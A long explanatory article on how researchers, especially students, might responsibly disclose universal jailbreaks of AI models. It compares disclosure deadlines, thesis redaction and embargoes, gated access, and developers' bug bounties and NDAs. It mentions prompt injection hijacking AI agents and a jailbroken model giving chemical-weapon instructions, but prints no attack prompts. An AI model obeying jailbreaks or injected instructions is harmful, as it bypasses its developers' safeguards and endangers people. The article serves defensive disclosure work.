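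One possible recipient is CERT/CC, which accepts reports through its case-handling platform, VINCE, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Staff at CERT/CC and on the AI incident team at the university's Software Engineering Institute review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw an ID in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard public list of security flaws, so that companies that build on a model can check whether the flaw affects them.

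It's too early to say whether any of this gets jailbreaks fixed. At launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. The published evidence comes from sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found. Their feedback was mostly about confusing terms and missing options. Nobody seems to have published how many real reports the site has delivered, or how many fixes followed.

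It is also unclear whether CERT/CC has the capacity to handle jailbreak reports. In July 2026, participants at a forum on AI tools that find ordinary software flaws told the CVE Program (2026), which runs the catalogue, that rising numbers of reports were adding to the work of checking and repairing flaws. If CERT/CC receives a similar increase, it will have to divide its attention between those reports and a jailbreak from a master's thesis.

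An author can adopt a disclosure policy without waiting for a clearing house. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, issued its own *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. The policy treats universal jailbreaks much like traditional security flaws, so developers hear first and the public generally hears within 60 days. Transluce may agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort at a fix. It may also publish without first warning developers that offer no safe harbour or have a record of retaliating against researchers.

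### A thesis due in 60 days

Tomas, another invented student, finds a universal jailbreak on 1 March, and his thesis is due on 30 April. The prompt works on hosted chatbots from three companies, A, B and C, and on an open-weight model from a fourth, D. He reports it to all four on the day he finds it and gives them 90 days. The 90 days end on 30 May, a month after his thesis is due.

Suppose the four respond as follows, and Tomas applies Project Zero's rules to each one separately.

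| Developer | Response | When the rules would release the details |
|---|---|---|
| A | Blocks the prompt on 21 March | 20 April |
| B | Blocks it on 15 May | 14 June |
| C | Replies on 10 March that it will not fix it | 10 March |
| D | Releases a safer version on 10 April, but old copies still answer | 10 May, on paper |

Project Zero publishes the details when a vendor refuses to issue a patch, so C's date comes first. This practice teaches vendors to take reports seriously. But Tomas has only one prompt, so publishing it because C refused would also expose A for 11 days and B for more than two months. To keep every promise to the hosted services, he would have to wait until 14 June, the latest of their dates. CERT/CC's 45 days would end on 15 April and Transluce's 60 days on 30 April, both before B has finished, so Tomas would have to agree an extension under either rule.

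He can still hand in the thesis on time. He can describe the finding in the main text and give the prompts to his examiners in a separate file. He has to keep the university from putting that file online, and if it publishes theses on approval, he needs to arrange this before he submits. Leaving the file out of the public version is simpler than asking for an embargo until mid-June. An embargo would hold back the whole thesis because of a page or two of text, and when it ended the repository would release a prompt that still works on old copies of D's model.

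The 90-day convention also depends on the reporter still being reachable at the end. By 14 June, Tomas may have graduated and lost his university email address, so B may be unable to reach him with a question about the fix. Tomas should name his supervisor on the report from the start, with a note of the agreed date. The same plan works if he finds the prompt only two weeks before his submission deadline. The agreed date then falls further after the deadline, but he has nothing to submit on that date.

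A more serious problem arises in the example if B does nothing. The ordinary rule would release the details on 30 May, and anyone could use the prompt on B's chatbot that evening. Tomas would do better to publish B's failure to act and withhold the prompt. CERT/CC might also be able to reach someone at B who ignored a student. Neither step would guarantee a fix, but publishing the prompt would not guarantee one either.

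### What counts as a flaw, and as a fix

Critics of the software analogy point out that a jailbreak has no faulty line of code behind it, whereas an ordinary software vulnerability usually comes from an error that a programmer can find and correct. Cattell and colleagues note that a developer may have to retrain a model or change what it is for, and that a system whose answers vary has no sharp boundary between working and broken. Developers can use this uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss the problem Tomas reported as one of the mistakes every model makes.

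Supporters reply that the security field's definition of a vulnerability is not limited to bad code. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) uses CERT/CC's definition, which covers any "set of conditions or behaviors" that lets someone violate a security policy, written or implied. A company that tells its model to refuse certain requests has such a policy. In Cattell and colleagues' own example of a spam filter, a report that the filter missed one email has little value, but a report of an easy way to get past it every time is valuable. A prompt that works in 80 of 100 trials on a wide range of requests is far closer to the second kind of report.

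That answers the objection to reporting, but it is harder to tell when the developer has fixed the problem. A's new safeguard might cut the success rate from 80 in 100 to 5 in 100, or it might block Tomas's exact wording but not a light rewrite. The last 30 days of the 90+30 rule start from the fix, so someone has to decide whether either result counts as a fix.

Software companies have the same trouble on a smaller scale. Project Zero has several times received patches that were incomplete, like the Barclays repair, or that introduced a new flaw. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which would make a 90-day deadline unreasonable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5 partly supports their view, but it dealt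 with a jailbreak the company called minor, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a developer can block a universal one.

The best reply is probably to agree on a test at the start. Transluce sometimes withholds a few of its attack prompts to check whether a developer has fixed the wider problem. Tomas could withhold a few variants too, and agree with A that a fix means bringing their success rate below some figure. The testing would take him an afternoon and give both sides a definite end to the embargo. It would also give him another reason not to print the text after a partial fix, when anyone writing a new variant could use the text as a good starting point.

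### One prompt and many developers

Tomas tested four models, so he knows of four developers to tell, but his prompt may work on a dozen other models. Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute, quoted by Carnegie Mellon University, says that someone who reports a flaw in one system usually isn't checking all the other companies' systems for it. The FLARE-AI survey found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' systems may have the same flaw.

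Software coordinators are used to flaws that affect several vendors, and their experience is most useful to a student in such cases. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) sets out a protocol for handling them, and CERT/CC will notify even vendors whose products turn out to be safe if they can contribute to a solution. These cases can take a long time. Google extended its disclosure deadline for Spectre and Meltdown, which affected processors from several makers, to 216 days, more than twice the usual period.

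Every extra recipient also adds a risk of leaks, so Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties and asks vendors not to share them unnecessarily. It has seen early sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and arguments over who gets included. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearing house would instead tell all affected companies at once. The risk of a leak is higher with a prompt, because a leaked email could contain everything a misuser needs, but a company that never hears about the prompt can't block it. On balance, the clearing house seems the better approach for hosted chatbots, where each company that is told can protect all its customers quickly. It would still be wise to send the full text only to the people making the fix and give everyone else a summary.

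### Models that nobody can patch

Coordinated disclosure helps least with D's open-weight model, because it does nothing about copies already downloaded. Telling D first is still worthwhile. D can train its next version to resist the prompt, as it did on 10 April in the example, and companies that host the model can add a filter. Transluce sometimes warns hosting platforms as well as developers for this reason.

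Supporters sometimes compare downloaded models with hardware, which is also hard to repair after sale. Project Zero applies its usual deadline to hardware and argues that makers can reduce the damage in reasonable time, even when old designs make it difficult. The comparison partly fails because the owner of a flawed processor generally wants the repair and will install it, while someone who wants forbidden help from a model controls their own copy and will keep the old version because it is flawed. Waiting longer for people to update therefore only gets the fix to those who were never going to misuse the model.

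Transluce makes an exception for this case and may withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors, especially for open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. Withholding them seems right for a universal jailbreak on a capable model, but it gives up the fixed date that was meant to stop companies from burying a finding. Tomas can still publish the result, name D's model and say when he reported the flaw. But he can't give a date after which printing the prompt will be safe, so a researcher who wants to check his success rate will have to ask him for the prompt.

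## The case for restricting access to the prompts

Most readers of Tomas's thesis need only his finding, so they would lose nothing if he left the prompt out. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs the exact text. An author can therefore publish the finding and withhold the prompts and code. Withholding them gives some protection even with an open-weight model, because it doesn't depend on anyone installing a fix.

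Restricting access is difficult because other researchers who want to check the result need the same text as a misuser, and whoever holds the prompt has to tell the two apart. Only four of the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's audit mention restricting their code.

### From redaction to permanent withholding

An author can redact a thesis by publishing it without the prompt, or withhold the prompt permanently by also refusing every later request for it, except perhaps from the developer. The table compares these two restrictions with four others.

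| Restriction | Who decides | How applicants are checked | How long it lasts | What it costs replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The author, sometimes with the university's agreement | No application route | Until the author releases the text | Readers must write their own prompt, so a different result may only reflect different wording |
| Release on request | The author | However the author likes, often just by email | As long as the author keeps answering | Depends on one person's goodwill |
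| Gated dataset | A committee or outside body | Identity, intended use and a signed agreement | As long as someone pays to run it | A delay, and no check by anyone it rejects |
| Thesis embargo | The university, at the student's request | The author may handle requests, or nobody can apply | Usually months to a few years | Readers lose the finding as well as the prompt |
| Restricted thesis appendix | The university | Often no application route | Depends on the university | Outsiders see results without prompts, and examiners may not assess the appendix |
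| Permanent withholding | The author | No application route | For good | Nobody else can repeat the exact test |

Redaction is the easiest of these for a student to arrange. Under the University of Bristol's *Delay public access to your dissertation (thesis)*, a student who makes minor redactions deposits both versions, and the university releases the redacted one without an embargo. However, according to the University of Cambridge's *What is considered sensitive information?*, an older guide, visitors to the university library could read the full version of a redacted thesis. Lena would do better to write the thesis without the prompts. Some universities will still let her cut them later. Oxford's Bodleian Libraries allow such cuts once a thesis is in the university archive, but no other changes, not even to correct mistakes.

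Release on request, which the ADVERSA preprint offers, has a poor record in other fields. According to Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told*, a 2022 study found that only 7% of authors who had promised to share data on request did so when approached. The rate among psychologists has been higher, but still below half. This is partly because nobody has settled which requests are reasonable or who may refuse them. An account on the Committee on Publication Ethics website describes critics who doubted an article's statistics and asked for its data. The article had promised the data on reasonable request, but its authors declined.

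An author who shares a jailbreak only on request can also give it to the wrong person. The author can check a stranger's email address and search for their name, but not much more, so a polite message from someone posing as a postdoc might be enough to get the file.

Gating a dataset leaves the decision about who gets access to people who have rules and some practice in making it. Before researchers can download the most sensitive studies listed by ImmPort, an American archive of immunology data, they must verify their identity, get their intended use approved and agree to a contract on how they will use the data. According to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) does not count a repository as controlled if it relies only on user registration. A download page where anyone can open an account and promise not to misuse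 the material would fail that standard, and it would not stop many misusers.

A thesis embargo would have held back Tomas's finding along with his prompt. Embargo rules vary between universities. At the University of Cambridge, an embargo lasts 12 months by default and six years at most. The author handles any requests during that time, and the thesis opens automatically when the embargo ends. The University of Canterbury accepts public safety as a reason for an embargo, normally for up to two years. Under MIT's *Holds and restrictions on thesis publication*, a student can get a hold of up to 90 days for privacy and security, which the Vice President for Research can extend. The archive must receive written notice before the thesis arrives, because it normally opens theses to the public on receipt.

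Cambridge also has stricter levels, under which nobody can view or request the thesis. A Degree Committee has to agree to them, and the indefinite version is for highly sensitive material that the student can't redact, such as information under export controls. MIT considers a security hold only if the student can't rewrite the thesis to remove the problem. A jailbreak prompt is easy to remove, so both universities would probably tell Lena to cut it. Students whose whole thesis becomes confidential can still publish something. The University of Twente requires them to write a summary of at least 3,000 words, according to its *Thesis* page, which is long enough to include a success rate.

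Putting the prompts in a restricted appendix lets the rest of the thesis stay public. The Bodleian Libraries say that Oxford's archive lets an author restrict part of a deposit. At Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e), doctoral candidates can put confidential company information in an appendix that the university does not have to publish. But according to TU/e's *Request embargo with Dean's approval*, the appendix is not part of the formal dissertation and the committee does not assess it. Under such a rule, Tomas's examiners would have to judge his thesis on the main text alone and would not be required to look at the prompts.

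Many of these rules are meant to protect trade secrets. TU/e's mechanical engineering department can keep a master's report confidential for five years instead of two if the company involved contributes €20,000 towards student scholarships. No company is likely to pay that to keep Lena's prompt confidential, and the report would become public after five years anyway.

The remaining option is to withhold the prompt permanently. This suits a case like Tomas's prompt for D's open-weight model, but it is the hardest restriction to defend to anyone who doubts the result.

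### How biosecurity researchers release material in tiers

The closest working model for sharing such material comes from biology. DNA synthesis companies screen orders so that nobody can simply buy the genes for a toxin. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft worked with the Nobel laureate David Baker to design variants of the toxin ricin with AI. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that they sent the sequences to four DNA companies and that virtually all the potentially harmful sequences passed screening. At a workshop in October 2023, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them against distributing their first paper.

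They dealt with the flaw much as software researchers would. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz describes 10 months of confidential work with the companies and others to develop and spread better screening. The group posted a preprint in December 2024, and Wittmann and colleagues published the full paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in *Science* in October 2025. The journal's peer reviewers had asked for some of the details the team was withholding. Rather than print everything, the team arranged for an outside non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), to hold the sensitive material and decide who gets it.

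Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS explained in a Microsoft Research podcast how the team sorted the material. For each kind, the team asked how much it would help someone who could already set up the public design tools. The rewritten protein sequences might save such a person some work. Adding a record of which sequences the screening had caught would save more, and the complete code might save more again. The team therefore put the three in separate tiers and published whatever made little difference.

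Lena could sort her own files in much the same way. A list of 500 prompts she tried is less dangerous without a column showing which ones worked, because someone who wanted to misuse them would have to test them all. She could share the unmarked list fairly freely and restrict access to the marked one.

Applicants to IBBIS give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If the committee approves, the applicant signs an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Alexanian described the intended test as one "not of what gets you in but what gets you out", meaning that most people with a reason to want the material should get it. Applicants without an institution can explain why they have none. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can reply.

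Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The scheme also has provisions for declassifying material once the risk falls and for handing it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. A student's promise to answer emails comes with no such funding or provisions.

The scheme has been useful more than once. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the updated screening could recognise dangerous sequences that a customer had split into short fragments. They published the results openly and again left the supplementary data with IBBIS. Because the team was largely the same as before, this is weak evidence that strangers will find the system easy to use. Nobody seems to have published how many people have applied, how long they waited or how many IBBIS turned away.

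Setting up the arrangement was slow. Wittmann said on the podcast that the screening companies had patched the original flaw within a week or two, and that the team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what to publish and how. A master's student can't spend that long on an appendix. Later authors could reuse the arrangement, but IBBIS works on biology, and there seems to be no equivalent body that Lena could give a file of jailbreaks to.

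Restricting access is more important for prompts than for protein designs, but also easier to defeat. As Alexanian pointed out, a biological design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, and DNA companies can still refuse the order. A prompt can be used without any such step. It may also be short enough to copy from a screen by hand, so one careless or dishonest applicant could make the restriction useless. For a hosted chatbot, though, access may only need to be restricted until the developer blocks the prompt.

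### How much redaction hides

All these restrictions rely on readers being unable to recreate the restricted part of a paper from the public part. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated system rebuilt 30 published attacks in an average of about 28 minutes each, eight of them from the text of the original papers alone. Withholding only the code therefore hides little if the paper describes the method in full. The system ran on AI models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

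Withholding the code still has some effect. Fang and colleagues compared rebuilding five of the attacks from the text alone with rebuilding them from the text and the original code. The attacks rebuilt from the text alone had an average success rate of 66.5%, and adding the code raised it to 86.3%. The code added only about five percentage points for two of the attacks, but nearly 49 for the most complicated one. Leaving it out may therefore be a real obstacle to rebuilding a complicated attack, but it hardly matters when the method is short and simple.

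Redaction may still work when a paper withholds its method as well as its prompts. Every paper in the test described its method, and the system copied prompt wording from the papers that included it, so even a paper without code may have included prompts. Fang and colleagues did not try to rebuild an attack from a paper that, like ADVERSA, gives only success rates and a general category of approach. A reader of such a paper would have to rediscover the method, and the 28-minute average does not show how long that would take.

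Lena should assume that anyone trying to rebuild her prompt has an AI coding agent. If the thesis explains the method step by step, that person could repeat her weeks of work in less than an hour. For redaction to protect anyone, she would have to leave out part of the method as well as the prompt. The thesis would lose more than it would by omitting an appendix, because the method may contain the diagnosis that Felten valued most in a security paper. She could give the developers the full explanation and publish a more general one, but some readers would certainly learn less.

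### Who gets access, and who can check the result

Critics of restricted access worry that it favours people at established institutions, and the rules of some existing databases support this concern. FITBIR's *Access Data*, which covers a US government collection of brain-injury research, requires applicants to be permanent employees at about the level of a tenure-track professor or senior researcher. This rules out postdoctoral fellows, trainees and lab technicians. FaceBase's *Access Standards Required Credentials for Controlled Access*, for an archive of research on the face and skull, also bars graduate students and postdocs from applying themselves. Under such rules, Lena couldn't ask to see another student's prompts, and an independent tester without an employer couldn't get access.

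Supporters can reply that these databases hold information about real patients, so their operators want an institution to take legal responsibility for it. An archive of jailbreaks could set different rules, as IBBIS did when it allowed applicants without an affiliation. FaceBase also lets trainees use the data under an approved supervisor, so Lena's supervisor might be able to apply for both of them. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, recommends matching access to the level of risk and balancing security against fair access. An archive that followed this advice could save its toughest checks for universal jailbreaks.

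This is a decent reply, but it depends on the committee. Its members will approve a professor with a long publication record more easily than a hobbyist, even if the rules treat them alike. Some rules also exclude people deliberately. The NIH standards restrict sharing with institutions in "countries of concern", which include China. A jailbreak archive that copied this rule would turn away researchers at Chinese universities who wanted to test DeepSeek's models, including copies running in other countries.

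Withholding prompts also makes a result harder to believe, and a developer could use that doubt to dismiss Lena. The DNA-screening team restored a good deal of information between the preprint and the Science paper, and Alexanian said that scientists who had read vaguer warnings about AI and biology found this work much more convincing because it included data.

Someone other than Lena, such as one of her examiners, a journal's reviewer or a researcher at another university, could run the test and publish the rate they got. Lena could also publish a cryptographic hash of her prompt file, a short string calculated from its contents. The string would not reveal the prompts, but anyone who later received the file could confirm that it was the one she had tested.

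A check by one chosen colleague is less valuable than a check open to anyone. This loss is greatest for an open-weight model, where the case for replication and the danger of publishing the prompt are both strongest. For such a model, keeping a copy under restricted access therefore seems better than either printing the prompt or destroying it.

Restricting access could also slow urgent research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post about a proposal to sort biological data into levels by risk, suggests that such a system would probably have restricted much of the early research on the virus when scientists urgently needed it. Someone building a defence against jailbreaks could likewise lose weeks waiting for a committee. The DNA companies avoided that delay because the researchers took the flaw straight to them, and the companies patched it while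 the details were still secret. Lena can do the same by sending her prompts to the developers at once and leaving the committee to deal with everyone else.

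## The case for reporting through developers' own programmes

Lena could also report her prompts to the companies whose models she tested, through each company's programme, and publish only what its terms allow. Some developers run bug bounties, and others run vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports without paying for them. Supporters of this approach point out that a developer can block a prompt while keeping its text private, so no committee has to control access to it.

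Most of these programmes don't accept jailbreaks, though. Those that pay for them usually admit only approved applicants, who have to sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to reveal their findings. Lena could therefore find that one company won't accept her report and that another won't let her include the result in her thesis.

### Why most bounties leave out jailbreaks

When OpenAI (2023) launched its first bug bounty, it offered between $200 and $20,000 for security flaws. It did not pay for problems with a model's answers unless they also affected security. OpenAI explained on the programme's page, quoted by TechTarget, that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research.

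A bounty works best when an engineer can repair a flaw and close the report. If a hundred people each send a slightly different jailbreak, the company has to decide whether it owes them for a hundred flaws or for one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. OpenAI currently offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology. At that rate, a hundred would cost $5 million, and many might exploit the same weakness.

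Google gives similar reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of the dedicated AI reward programme it opened in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it does not consider such a programme "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It has also described fixing jailbreaks as long-term work across several disciplines. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes a further reason from Google, that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session".

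This makes more sense when compared with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that someone else's AI system will read. The system may then leak that person's data or change their account. Google's programme excludes prompt injection itself, but it pays up to $20,000 for an attack that alters a victim's account or data in one of its main products. Multipliers can raise this to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The user isn't the victim of a jailbreak, so a security team that protects customers can reasonably leave jailbreaks to another team, but the company still needs a team to handle them.

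Piao and colleagues compare chatbots to spell-checkers, which will correct the spelling in an abusive letter. Nobody could claim a bounty for reporting that. The comparison helps the developers, since a tool isn't faulty just because its user has bad intentions. But AI companies say that their models refuse certain requests, which the makers of spell-checkers never said about their products.

Developers also have to read whatever people send them. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports complaints from technology companies that large numbers of poor AI-written reports make real flaws harder to spot. An open jailbreak channel could attract even more poor reports, because anyone with a chatbot account can send a screenshot of a rude answer. Limiting the channel to invited people keeps the number of reports down. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation,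 suggested in a 2023 report that AI companies invite trusted bug hunters to test their internal systems, or run open contests with a panel of judges.

OpenAI has since begun paying for some jailbreaks despite its original objection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) describes a round that opened in April 2026. Participants had to find one prompt that got a model to answer all five of OpenAI's biology safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. This suggests that a developer can make jailbreaks discrete enough for a bounty by deciding in advance what counts as success, even if the underlying weakness has no clear boundary.

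### What the main developers accept

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public on 25 March 2026. It runs on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, as does OpenAI's older security programme. The older programme has rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The new bounty covers AI risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, such as a prompt injection that hijacks someone else's AI agent at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a clear, separate fix. Lena's prompt might not qualify for this exception, because it would mostly harm people other than the user.

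OpenAI takes reports of universal jailbreaks in biology through a private scheme, the Bio Bounty Program. On 9 July 2026 it made the programme ongoing and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000, with smaller discretionary awards for partial success (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if accepted. The programme started with GPT-5.6, and OpenAI tells participants when the scope changes, so prospective applicants can't be sure which newer models it covers.

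Anthropic's public bounty on HackerOne covers flaws in its infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but Anthropic asks people to email them with enough detail for its staff to reproduce the problem. It also runs a private bounty for universal jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that beat an unreleased safeguard (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025), and it later moved participants to newer models.

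Anthropic's most open channel is for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, but Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. The company announced the channel as the US government lifted the export controls on that model (Quartz, 2026).

| Programme | Jailbreaks in scope? | Who can take part | Payment for a jailbreak | NDA | Right to publish | Right to tell other developers |
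|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | No, with rare exceptions | The public | Case by case | None mentioned at launch | Not specified at launch | Not specified at launch |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Universal ones in biology | Approved applicants | $50,000, less for partial success | Yes | Only with consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic public bounty | No, but accepts them by email | The public, except people under US sanctions | None | None in the policy | After written confirmation | Yes |
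| Anthropic CBRN bounty | Universal ones on these weapons | Invited or approved applicants | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | Yes | Only with consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic cyber channel | Hacking-related ones in Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No | After agreeing the timing | Yes |
| Google AI programme | No, in-product reporting instead | n/a | None | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Meta | No | n/a | None | n/a | n/a | n/a |
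| SpaceXAI | No, email address instead | n/a | None | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Piao and colleagues count Microsoft among the nine vendors most supportive of AI reports. Microsoft has changed its AI rules more often than any other company in their survey, and it publishes its own severity table for AI flaws. But the survey doesn't break down jailbreak coverage by vendor, so it doesn't show whether Microsoft would pay for a jailbreak.

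Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product reporting and found it inadequate. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and has nowhere to describe the method. A separate form for legal complaints comes with a warning that Google may take no action. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, directs people to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A single case doesn't show how the company treats every report, but this report concerned one of the most serious kinds of misuse.

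They also argue that Anthropic treats hacking and CBRN jailbreaks differently because of outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. The timing supports them, but Anthropic may instead have expected a hacking channel without an NDA to be safer than a CBRN one. The company notes that the security community has long considered responsible public disclosure a net benefit, because defenders gain more from it than attackers. Biology has no equally settled tradition of disclosure.

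OpenAI's rewards show how much it values these findings. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company raised its rewards for ordinary security flaws in November 2026. A critical flaw in ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $172,000 with bonuses. A universal biology jailbreak therefore earns more than the base reward for most critical security flaws but less than a third of the maximum. Good pay matters because someone without a well-paid legitimate channel might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Anthropic itself has warned of this, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note.

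### How many companies accept these reports

The six developers in the table are among the best known, and smaller companies may have no programme at all. Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI vendors from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's reporting policy in security.txt files (where websites can list a contact for security reports), on the main bounty platforms and through web searches, then checked its official website. They found 168 policies and picked out those that mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Two authors independently classified a sample of 100 passages and mostly agreed, and the first author classified the rest.

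| Finding | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting channel | 96 of 264 vendors | 36% |
| Policy mentions AI vulnerabilities | 48 of 264 vendors | 18% |
| Jailbreaking in scope | 3 of 11 mentions | 27% |
| Prompt injection in scope | 10 of 14 mentions | 71% |

The 27% is based on only 11 mentions of jailbreaking in the policies, so it is not the share of all AI companies that accept jailbreak reports. If one more vendor accepted them, the figure would rise to 36%. Most vendors' policies do not mention jailbreaks. Some of these vendors may accept reports in practice, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor did when it fixed a prompt injection that its policy didn't cover. The gap between jailbreaking and prompt injection is still probably real, since it fits the reasons Google and OpenAI give for paying only when there is a victim other than the user.

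The 36% figure may also overstate Lena's difficulty, because it includes companies that sell data-science software, 68% of which had no channel. Only 8% of model providers, the companies she most needs to reach, lacked one. She is more likely to find a channel that excludes jailbreaks than no channel at all.

Piao and colleagues also recorded why vendors excluded AI flaws of all types. The vendors most often said the flaw had too little demonstrable impact (eight cases) or was expected behaviour (seven). Five said nobody could reproduce the problem reliably, four that the risk was low and only two that patching was impossible. OpenAI's well-known argument about fixing jailbreaks is therefore not typical. Lena could answer several of the more common objections with careful evidence, such as a success rate over 100 trials.

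These figures run only to August 2025, before OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic its cyber channel. Policies change quickly, and Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes by 46 vendors since 2018. They worry that companies are selling products while admitting they can't directly fix them. They compare this to the old software habit that Ross Anderson, who refused to take down Choudary's thesis, summed up as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three".

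### What an NDA protects

Confidentiality is easy to justify while a jailbreak still works. An informal promise to wait depends on the researcher keeping it, whereas an NDA gives the company a legal claim if they publish early. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, among the main critics of these NDAs, accept that the agreements address a serious risk.

Confidentiality also lets a company show outsiders a safeguard before the public can attack it. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 bounty tested a system that had not yet been deployed, so the company could fix any weakness they found before misusers could exploit it. Participants also had permission to do testing that usage policies normally forbid. A student who finds a jailbreak in a released chatbot lacks that permission, and misusers can already exploit the weakness.

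An NDA that still hides the finding after a fix is much harder to defend. Anthropic's CBRN programme forbids participants from disclosing "even resolved" jailbreaks outside the programme without consent, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Under such terms, the public may never learn that a model had a serious weakness or how long the company took to fix it. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

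A developer could reply that an old jailbreak is still dangerous because it may work on other companies' models, and someone could adapt it to get around the fix. That is a good reason to keep the prompt private, but not to hide that it existed. The narrower NDAs that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose make the same distinction, and would also let participants warn governments and other affected developers.

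Tomas would care a great deal about being allowed to warn other developers, because his prompt works on models from four companies. Suppose that on 1 March, before telling anyone else, he had submitted it to a private bounty at A under an NDA like OpenAI's. A could still have blocked the prompt on 21 March. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether such agreements let a participant report the same jailbreak elsewhere, so Tomas might have had to ask A's permission to warn B, C and D. A would have had little commercial reason to agree quickly, and its competitors' chatbots would have stayed exposed until it did.

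He would also have needed A's consent to describe the finding in the thesis due on 30 April. His examiners are outsiders too, so even a confidential file for them might break the agreement. If A refused, he couldn't submit two months of work. A student should therefore get written permission for the thesis before signing, including permission to show the evidence to examiners. Warning the other developers first is also safer, although the student might lose the reward.

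NDAs may deter some of the people developers most want to hear from. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, users of the forum Hacker News objected that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their submission. One user who was interested in the subject wrote that an NDA was "a lot to ask". A few comments can't show how many skilled testers stay away. But in April OpenAI promised the $25,000 only to the first person to succeed on all five questions, so someone who came second could give up the right to publish and still receive nothing.

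### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

Once Lena has submitted her prompt, the developer also decides how much it matters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies often grade jailbreaks by unpublished criteria, and that one developer may treat a jailbreak as trivial when another considers it very serious. A company that advertises how well its model withstands testing has an obvious reason to choose the lower grade. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. Despite these contacts, he says, companies dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetable for improving safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

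Both of them find jailbreaks or work with people who do, so they aren't neutral. A tester has reasons to exaggerate a finding, and a company has reasons to play it down, which is an argument for having someone else decide close cases. They suggest that researchers should be able to appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics.

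A developer has a fair reason to keep some of its test private. If OpenAI published its five biology questions, participants could write a prompt that worked on those questions and little else, and the questions might point misusers to the topics OpenAI worries about most. But OpenAI could still publish its standard for judging whether an answer is dangerous, in enough detail for a biologist to apply, without publishing the questions. Anthropic has already published a draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks, so at least one developer thinks some openness about grading is safe.

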